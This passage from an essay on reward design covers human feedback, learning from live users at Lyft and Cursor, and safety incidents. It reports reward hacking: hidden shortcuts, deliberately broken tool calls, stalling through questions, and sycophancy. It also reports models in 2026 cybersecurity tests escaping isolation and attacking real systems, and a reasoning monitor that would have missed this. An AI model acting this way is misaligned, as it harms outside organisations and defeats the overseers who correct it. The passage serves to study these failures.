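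Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silently and 89 openly. If the total then rose by 26 per cent, the model would have taken 126 by the end, about 46 silently and 80 openly. Someone who counted only the open ones would see an improvement, although the model was cheating more often.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a similar Google run, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The penalty on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the first run.

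The gripper and the language model both earned a higher reward by changing what the watcher could see. Better visual cues fixed the problem for the gripper. Penalizing the language model for what it revealed made that evidence less reliable, so a designer may have to leave some of what the watcher sees out of the reward and use it only to check on the agent.

### Judging conversations in a playroom

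Mathewson's argument is strongest for tasks that involve another person, which backflips and Atari games do not. A team at DeepMind built a simulated house to study such tasks. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes the first version, the Playroom, as a set of rooms that change between episodes and contain toys, furniture and household objects. One player gives instructions or asks questions, and the other moves around, handles objects and replies.

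In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) started with an agent that had learned by imitating people in this house. People then played with the agent for five minutes at a time, choosing their own requests or following a prompt such as "Ask the other player to hand you something". In some sessions, a second person watched and took over the agent's controls when it was failing.

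Other people watched recordings of the sessions and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. If the instruction was to put a tissue roll in the bath, a rater might give a positive mark when the agent picked it up and a negative one when the agent dropped it. The team did not ask raters to compare sessions, because one might be about arranging fruit and the next about the colour of a chair. The team collected 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 sessions, or roughly 30,000 hours of recordings.

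A positive mark implies that the situation after it is better than the situation before it, so the Bradley–Terry formula can compare two moments within a single session. The result is a number U for how well the session is going at each moment, and the reward for a step is the change in that number:

rₜ = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Suppose U is 0 at the start, 2 when the agent picks up the tissue roll, and 5 when the roll is in the bath. The agent earns 2 and then 3. If it drops the roll along the way and U falls back to 0, it loses the 2 it had earned. Without discounting, the rewards for a whole session add up to the final U minus the initial U, so the agent cannot gain reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll. It can gain reward this way if the reward model gives a higher U with each repetition, which is possible because U depends on everything that has happened so far.

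The agent could not practise with live people during training, so the team replayed recorded instructions in the same rooms, and the agent tried to carry them out. A recorded person cannot answer a question, so the agent could not learn to ask which of two cups someone meant.

When people played with the finished agents and judged them, the agents trained on the reward model succeeded about 92 per cent as often as human players and more often than agents trained only by imitation. On an automatic test of putting one object next to another, the additional training roughly doubled the success rate.

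The Interactive Agents Team also trained agents on hand-coded rewards for six simple skills, such as lifting, counting and naming colours. These agents did well on automatic tests of those skills but struggled when people gave them instructions in their own words. Of all the experiments so far, this comes closest to a direct test of Mathewson's claim, because it compares coded rewards with human judgement on a task whose aim is to satisfy people. However, the feedback was expensive, and the people who judged the final agents shared the raters' view of success, so their judgements would not have revealed a problem that neither group could see.

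### A competition without a score

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes a competition on tasks that are hard to score automatically, set in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with them. The organisers deliberately provided no reward function, whereas a sister competition, MineRL Diamond, used tasks with known rewards. The BASALT tasks included building a house in the style of a village and making an attractive waterfall. A program can easily detect flowing water, but a person has to judge whether the waterfall is attractive.

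Entrants in the 2021 BASALT competition could use any kind of feedback that a contractor who knew Minecraft could give after at most 30 minutes of extra instruction. *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the three winning teams used very different approaches and achieved similar overall performance, each doing well on different tasks. The contest attracted fewer entries than MineRL Diamond.

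The 2022 contest focused on adapting large pre-trained models with human feedback. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes how the organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system for games, to rank the entries from human judgements. As with chess ratings, an entry gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one, and TrueSkill also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

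BASALT shows that researchers can run a fair contest without a coded reward, which partly answers the worry that agents with different rewards have no common standard. It is weaker evidence that people's opinions make good rewards for training, because the organisers described the tasks in words and let teams choose their own methods, including imitation of human players. An entry could therefore do well without ever learning from a reward. A TrueSkill rating also measures an entry only against the others, so if every entry in the waterfall task were bad, the best of them would still come first.

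### Robots that practise without resets

Apart from the TurtleBot, all of these agents learned in simulators. Seventy hours of practice for a backflip would take a physical robot almost three days, and someone would have to stand it up after every fall. A physical robot also needs sensors to detect whether it has succeeded, and the scene does not reset automatically between attempts.

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove the person from this process. Their robot hand practised turning a valve and sliding beads along a rod. A user supplied pictures of the finished task, and a classifier learned to distinguish them from pictures taken during practice. The robot received more reward when the classifier rated its current view as more likely to show a finished task. The classifier kept training on new pictures from practice,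 labelled as failures, which made its weaknesses harder for the robot to exploit.

The robot replaced resets by alternating between two policies. The first attempted the task, and the second earned reward for reaching unfamiliar arrangements of the objects, which gave the first a new starting point. This works for a valve, which can turn either way indefinitely, but it would work badly in a kitchen, where a robot seeking unfamiliar arrangements of crockery would eventually drop some on the floor.

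The person contributed at the beginning, by choosing the pictures. For the kitchen robot, these might be photographs of a tidy worktop, which the robot could match by hiding the dirty pans.

### People who take the controls

Later systems brought the person back to correct the robot's actions. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, HIL-SERL. Before practice begins, people label camera images as successes or failures to train a classifier. The robot then receives a reward when the classifier classifies the task as complete. During practice, a person with a hand-held controller can take over, steer the robot out of trouble and hand control back. The robot learns from these corrections and from its own attempts, and the person intervenes less as it improves.

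After one to two and a half hours of practice per task, the robots succeeded almost every time at jobs such as fitting parts to a computer motherboard and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. That practice time covers one task in one setting, so a robot with a hundred kitchen jobs would need several weeks of a supervisor's working time.

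A correction gives the robot more information than a spectator's disapproval, because it shows what to do next. It can also prevent damage, as a mentor's help can in the theoretical work on irreversible mistakes. But the person has to be quick, attentive and able to do the task by remote control. Nobody could have corrected the simulated backflip by remote control, but people could still judge it because they only had to recognise a good one.

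Sergey Levine, who worked on the valve-turning system and HIL-SERL, also co-founded Physical Intelligence, which applied a related method to a much larger model in November 2025. This vision-language-action model, π*0.6, takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It first learns from demonstrations, then practises while people correct some of its mistakes and label each attempt as a success or a failure.

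The reward is −1 for every step until the attempt ends, with a large additional penalty for failure, so the robot does best by finishing quickly. A second network learns from many labelled attempts to predict the remaining return. Suppose it predicts −300 at one moment and −200 after 50 more steps. The robot received a reward of −50 over those steps while the predicted return rose by 100, so their advantage is −50 + (−200) − (−300) = 50. If the robot had fumbled and the prediction had fallen to −320, the advantage would have been −70.

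Training labels each action as better or worse than expected, and always labels human corrections as better. When the robot is working, it gives its policy the "better" label as an input to get actions of that kind. COACH also used advantages, which measure how much better or worse an action is than expected, but the trainer had to supply them and so had to guess how well the robot usually performed. Here the trainer only has to say whether the box got folded, and the network estimates the advantages.

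On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of jobs the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. Physical Intelligence had the robot make espresso for 13 hours and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Both runs took place after training, so they don't show how much practice the robot needed. A label of success or failure is coarse. If it covers only whether the coffee was made, a robot that splashes the counter while making it gets the same reward as one that doesn't.

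### Replacing the watcher with a model

People still had to label the attempts, and in 2026 several groups tried using vision-language models, which take in both images and text, to do this instead. *RoboReward* (2026) introduced a large set of real robot recordings for training and testing such models as judges. No existing model did well across all the tasks. The researchers trained two of their own and used the larger, which has 8 billion parameters, to supply rewards to a physical robot. The robot learned better with these rewards than with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as with rewards from people.

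*Beyond Pixels* (2026) gives one reason why such judges struggle. A vision-language model can often distinguish a finished task from an unfinished one, but its scores for nearly identical moments are too inconsistent to guide each movement. Suppose a robot's true progress towards plugging in a cable goes from 0.50 to 0.51 to 0.52, and the model's scores are 0.50, 0.58 and 0.49. If the reward is the change in score, the robot gets 0.08 for the first movement and -0.09 for the second, although both made the same progress.

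Models trained on large collections of robot demonstrations give more accurate scores, but they can fail when the same scene looks different, perhaps because someone has changed the tablecloth. *Beyond Pixels* proposes a method called FLORA, which learns a smoother measure of progress from a handful of demonstrations and applies it to new variants of a task without further training. It pays for progress by potential-based shaping, in which the additional reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

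F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the measure of progress. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding a reward of this form does not change which policy is best. A designer can therefore use it to speed up learning without the risk that came with paying a chess program for captures. The proof covers only the additional reward, so something else still has to define success correctly.

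*Large Reward Models* (2026) also uses vision-language models to produce rewards while a robot practises. In side-by-side recordings of physical robots, this training corrected several kinds of failure. These examples show that a model can supply a useful reward for particular tasks, but they don't measure how often it would reward the wrong behaviour.

Unlike a person, a model can watch every attempt without getting tired. But it learned what success looks like from recordings that people chose or labelled, and its only view is through the camera. The video judges in the BIRD experiments became less reliable as agents improved, and a gripper placed in front of the camera might fool a model as easily as it fooled people.

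## What deployed systems show

In most of these experiments, people watched an agent because a researcher had asked them to. Users of a finished product respond to its agent as they use it, by accepting a suggestion, undoing an edit or cancelling a ride. A company can turn those responses into rewards without hiring anyone to watch.

Mistakes do more harm in a product than in a laboratory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes researchers as used to "simulator omnipotence", because they can try any action and generate millions of attempts at almost no cost. When an agent learns inside a product, a customer bears the consequences of each bad attempt.

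### Matching drivers and riders at Lyft

Since 2021, the ride service Lyft has matched drivers with passengers using an agent that keeps learning while in use. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe it as the first documented ridesharing system to learn in real time.

Always sending the nearest driver can waste time. In one example, driver B is two minutes from the first passenger and driver A is three minutes away. If B takes that passenger, A has to drive ten minutes to the next one, and the two pick-ups take 12 minutes in total. If A takes the first passenger, B can reach the second in five minutes, which brings the total down to 8 minutes. Lyft therefore collects requests for a few seconds and assigns them together.

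The agent also considers where each trip will leave the driver. It estimates V, the amount that an average driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. Leaving out cancellations and discounting, the value of a trip is

value = fare + V(destination) − V(starting point)

Suppose V is $100 where a driver is waiting. A $20 fare to a quiet suburb, where V is $70, is worth 20 + 70 − 100 = −$10. A $12 fare to an airport that is short of drivers, where V is $105, is worth $17. The system searches for the set of matches with the highest total value, then uses the results to correct its estimates of V. If each correction removes a tenth of the error, the airport trip raises V at the starting point from $100 to $101.70. In Miami, the estimates rose on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and fell back by the end of the week.

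The reward is the fare, or zero while the driver waits. This reward is grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense. It is also unusually safe, because Lyft already records every fare and the agent can only choose who picks up whom, so its worst mistakes are long waits and missed rides. Azagirre and colleagues also estimated V with a weighted sum instead of a neural network, which they considered too opaque for such an important part of the business.

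### Switching the agent on and off

Companies usually test a change with an A/B test, giving it to a random half of their users and comparing the two halves. This would have misled Lyft because both groups share the same drivers. If the new agent moved drivers to places with too few of them, and failed requests fell from 10 to 9 per cent for everyone, both groups would show 9 per cent and the agent would appear to have had no effect.

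Lyft instead switched the agent on and off for a whole region at a time, a design known as a switchback experiment. In a simplified version, a coin toss decides whether the agent is on from midnight to 1 a.m. on Monday. The next hour gets the opposite setting, and the whole schedule is reversed the following week, so the agent is on and off equally often in busy and quiet hours. Drivers took two to three hours to spread out after each switch, so the team needed blocks of more than four hours and discarded the data around each change. The test covered every Lyft region and lasted a month.

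With the agent on, the share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13 per cent, cancellations by riders fell by 3 per cent, and five-star ratings rose by 1 per cent. The reward included none of these quantities, so they are a useful check that the agent had not raised drivers' earnings at the riders' expense. But they are averages, and could hide worse service for people who take short, cheap trips.

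Azagirre and colleagues also report more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. That figure comes from Lyft's internal models, which extrapolate from the test to a full year. The test ran while Lyft was still recovering from the pandemic and drivers were scarce, so the gain might be smaller when drivers are plentiful.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model behind Tab on these choices.

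A wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer, so the model has to learn when to stay silent. One option is to train a second model that predicts whether the user will accept a suggestion, and to hide those that are unlikely to succeed. Jackson and colleagues instead put the decision into the reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

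0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making none. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance then earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15. The model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The designers don't have to tell the model this chance, but they do have to decide that 25 per cent is the right threshold. The reward in actual use is more complicated and also depends on the length of the suggestion.

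The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to send the new version to users and collect fresh responses. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so a two-hour round covers about 33 million of them, although many produce no suggestion. By contrast, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons.

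The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If that increase is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, and the benefit came from showing fewer bad ones. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new model would make 79, of which users would accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

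Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion shows that the programmer liked the look of the code, but not that it works. This is close to what Silver and Sutton call a prejudgement, because the programmer usually decides before running the code. The model could therefore learn to suggest code that looks right but fails later. The acceptance rate would not reveal this, and Jackson and colleagues report no measure of whether the accepted code was correct.

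### Training Composer on its users

Cursor's Composer reads and edits files, runs commands and answers questions, so a single request can involve many steps. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how they had begun to train it on users' responses.

Programming is easier to simulate than most real-world work. A simulated computer can hold the same files and run the same commands as a real one, whereas a simulated kitchen only approximates friction and breakage. But Composer also works with a person, who may give vague instructions, leave out an important detail or object to a change they did not ask for. Jackson and colleagues found users much harder to simulate than the computer. Researchers have built models that imitate users, but any mistake in such a model becomes a mistake in the agent's training. The difficulty of simulating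 users supports Mathewson's case for acting in the real world.

Each round of training on real users has these steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' sessions with the current version of Composer.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model to earn more of those rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of test tasks to check that it has not become worse.
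5. If it passes, Cursor releases it and the next round begins.

A round takes about five hours, so the model a programmer uses in the evening may differ from the one they used in the morning. The responses are noisy, and Cursor needs many of them to make progress.

An A/B test of Composer 1.5 produced these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
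| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

An edit that remains in the code is better evidence of quality than an accepted suggestion, because the user has had time to run it and remove it. It is not proof, since people also keep code when they have not noticed a fault. If the first change is relative and 80 of every 100 edits remained before it, about 82 would remain afterwards. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is unclear how precise these small differences are.

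### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Composer acts on the user's computer only through tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format, such as a request to read a file. A call with a formatting error does not run. At first, Cursor discarded examples with these broken calls instead of training on them. Composer learned to issue broken calls deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because a broken call could never lead to a negative reward.

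To calculate the incentive, suppose a successful attempt earns 1, a failed one earns −1, and a discarded one earns 0. If p is the chance of success, an honest attempt earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average.

| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |

Breaking the call gives a higher expected reward whenever success is less likely than failure. A harsher penalty would make this worse. If the penalty for failure were 3 instead of 1, breaking the call would give a higher expected reward whenever the chance of success was below 75 per cent.

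The model learned to make broken calls even though its designers discarded those examples. One explanation is that training made genuine attempts at difficult tasks less likely each time they failed. The probabilities of all the model's options must add up to 1, so options that training never penalized, such as broken calls, became more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. As the last column shows, a genuine attempt then gets a higher reward on average whenever it has any chance of success.

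The other loophole was that Composer could not lose reward for code it had not written, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Clarifying a vague request can prevent hours of wasted work, but the reward did not discourage excessive questions, and Composer edited code less and less often. Cursor noticed the decline by monitoring the rate of edits, then changed the reward to stabilise that rate.

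Cursor's two products show that the effect of giving an agent zero reward for not acting depends on the task. Tab gets zero when it makes no suggestion, and its designers wanted it to stay silent when it was unsure. The programmer can then keep typing. Someone who asks Composer to fix a fault has nothing until it acts, so if it can ask unlimited questions without penalty, it can avoid doing the job.

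Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users but also harder to get away with. In a simulator, an agent that cheats gets a higher score, whereas a user who needs working code will complain, and each complaint helps the designers repair the reward. This is plausible for faults that users can see, such as an assistant that keeps asking questions. But users may not notice code that works today and will be hard to change next year, and then the designers have no complaint to learn from.

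Most users currently respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer without supervision, so responses will become rarer but apply to a finished result. That would make the reward more grounded, but it would also slow each round of learning.

### What still happens in the simulator

Developers still train agents in simulation as well as with real users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later version of Composer whose main reinforcement learning takes place in simulated Cursor sessions modeled on real ones. The model is rewarded for writing correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice.

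The designers also adjust these rewards based on what they see the agent do. During training, they saw it write long reasoning in code comments and at times use only the command line. They occasionally added rewards to correct such behavior. One penalty applies when Composer makes a to-do list and leaves items unfinished. GT Sophy's designers worked in much the same way, but in a racing game.

Users also care about speed, and a fixed charge for every step would discourage the agent from taking on long jobs. Cursor therefore uses a penalty that rises more and more slowly:

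C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is the agent's total effort, including reasoning and tool calls, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of effort add 2 to the penalty, but three more units after the first 99 add only about 0.3. This gives the agent a strong reason to answer easy questions quickly without pushing it much to abandon difficult ones.

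Cursor draws its tests from its own engineers' work to make them realistic. The typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and the instructions are much shorter. These tasks reproduce the vagueness of real requests better than a benchmark that spells everything out. But they come from one company's engineers, who may not want the same things as Cursor's other users.

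### Replacing clicks with a written standard

A new product may have too few users to learn from. Alibaba's shopping assistant shows customers clickable follow-up questions, such as one offering to narrow a search by price. *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier method for such suggestions relied on more than 20 million records of user behaviour, which a newly launched assistant does not have.

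They also distrust clicks as a reward. A customer may click on a suggestion that the assistant cannot answer, or one that mentions a feature the product lacks. Sun and colleagues therefore had a language model score each suggestion for whether the assistant could answer it, whether it was factually sound and whether it added something to the conversation. The three scores are multiplied:

score = answerability × factuality × information gain

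A tempting question about a nonexistent feature might score 1, 0 and 1. The average of these scores is 0.67, but their product is 0, so multiplying them keeps interest from offsetting a false claim. When the designers found new kinds of bad suggestions in live traffic, they could add examples to the judge's instructions.

In live tests, the finished system increased the number of orders by 8.47 per cent and the value of sales by 12.81 per cent, compared with a simpler system trained by reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues do not report a live comparison with a system rewarded for clicks, and their own system began by imitating suggestions that customers had clicked, so the result does not show that written standards make a better reward than clicks. It does show that a designer can use customers' behaviour to check an agent without using that behaviour as the reward, although higher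 sales do not prove that customers bought what they needed.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, so OpenAI had plenty of feedback when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that month. The update still made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and praised them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

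According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training used a weighted combination of reward signals, and an update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. A user plans to spend all their savings on a café and asks for an opinion. A candid answer points out the risks, and a flattering one praises the user's courage. The main signal gives the candid answer 8 points and the flattering one 5, while a signal trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 5 and 9. The total reward is the main score plus w times the ratings score, where w is a weight the designer chooses.

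| Weight on thumbs (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 13 | 14 |

The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.75, although the main signal has not changed. Several additions that each look harmless can together have the same effect. With w at 0.5, the candid answer leads by 1 point, so another change that favoured flattery by 1.5 points would reverse the result. Alone, that second change would only have reduced the candid answer's lead from 3 points to 1.5. OpenAI similarly reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

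Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and an A/B test, in which users seemed to like the new model. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because the users' responses were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

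Both sides of this dispute inside OpenAI relied on human opinion. Users pressed a button to rate a single answer to their own question, while testers compared the model's general manner with their idea of what an assistant should be like. The testers' unease is the sort of judgement that Mathewson wants to use, but it was not expressed as a number, and OpenAI followed the signals that were. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such concerns even when the A/B tests look good.

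The case supports early use to a degree, because a few days with real users exposed a fault that the tests had missed. But while OpenAI could restore the model, it could not undo any rash actions people had already taken with the model's encouragement.

### How far to trust a company's own account

Most of this evidence comes from the companies that built the products. Their reports are good evidence that particular faults occurred. Cursor's engineers had little reason to invent two loopholes in their own reward, and anyone can check the arithmetic of the discarded tool calls. OpenAI's admission that it overruled its testers is also credible because it reflects badly on the company.

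The reported benefits are harder to assess because outsiders cannot rerun the tests. Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI had to explain ChatGPT's flattery because millions of people could see it, but exploits that nobody notices go unreported, and companies rarely write about experiments they abandon. These accounts therefore cannot show how common reward hacking is in products, or how often companies tried to learn from users and gave up.

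These deployments also leave open which part of a system produced the gain. Behdin and colleagues use Cursor Tab and Lyft to support their case for agents that never stop learning. But Lyft compared its new agent with an older method that did not plan ahead. Planning ahead might have produced most of the improvement even if Lyft had stopped updating V after a month. Cursor compared a new Tab model with the previous one. A direct test would start with two copies of the same agent, let only one continue learning, and compare them several months later.

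### Models that reached real systems during tests

Cursor Tab can do little harm while it learns, because it can only display suggestions. In 2026, agents with far more freedom harmed outsiders during tests that their developers had meant to isolate from the real world.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems. In these exercises, the model has to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. In several exercises, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In four incidents, the models broke into real organisations' systems.

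Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It described them as closer to operational failures, and thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation as too confident. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that it had inferred too much about their beliefs from those statements.

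Anthropic edited the record of the most serious incident to make the signs that the target was real clearer, then ran the model again from that point. The model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it continued the attack. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing its task. It found no attempt by the models to conceal anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

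Nobody intervened in time, even though the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic discovered one January incident only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. A later search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious. Anthropic also tested a new monitoring program that reads a model's reasoning after a run. It would have missed the worst incident, because the model's reasoning led the program to treat the target as simulated. This is a serious difficulty for a proposal that depends on observers.

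The incidents do not show how a coding assistant or a household robot would behave. In the exercises, the models were told to attack something but not which systems they were allowed to touch, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. The models were also taking a test, not learning from people's responses. Anthropic looked for a cause in its training and found no single one, which weakens the suspicion that practice in artificial settings had taught the models to doubt that real ones were real. The evaluation organisation METR has agreed to investigate independently, which matters because Anthropic has already had to revise its own account once.

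### OpenAI moves its training offline

OpenAI had a similar incident in July 2026. Its models got around the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. They then compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI announced stronger security for its research environments and more monitoring of models' reasoning in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

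An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training on September 20. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours, then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the rules that followed. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a connection to the internet, and it repeatedly tests the barriers by having its strongest models try to break through them. If a model gets out, the system automatically stops the job. A central control can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That limit would have made little difference in September, because most of the delay came before anyone gave the order,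 but the automatic stop might have helped.

According to a summary by 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives three reasons for stricter rules during research than after release. Models in training have not yet had their full safety training and review. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than any customer could, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves too many actions for people to check each one.

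These are all reasons not to let a powerful agent act freely in the world from the start. The last one also limits what human observers can contribute.

OpenAI still relies on real use, but only after rewards inside a closed environment have shaped much of the model's behaviour. Once a model has passed tests of its behaviour, employees use it for their actual work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI monitors the model there and uses the findings to decide whether to release it to the public. A further review comes before that release.
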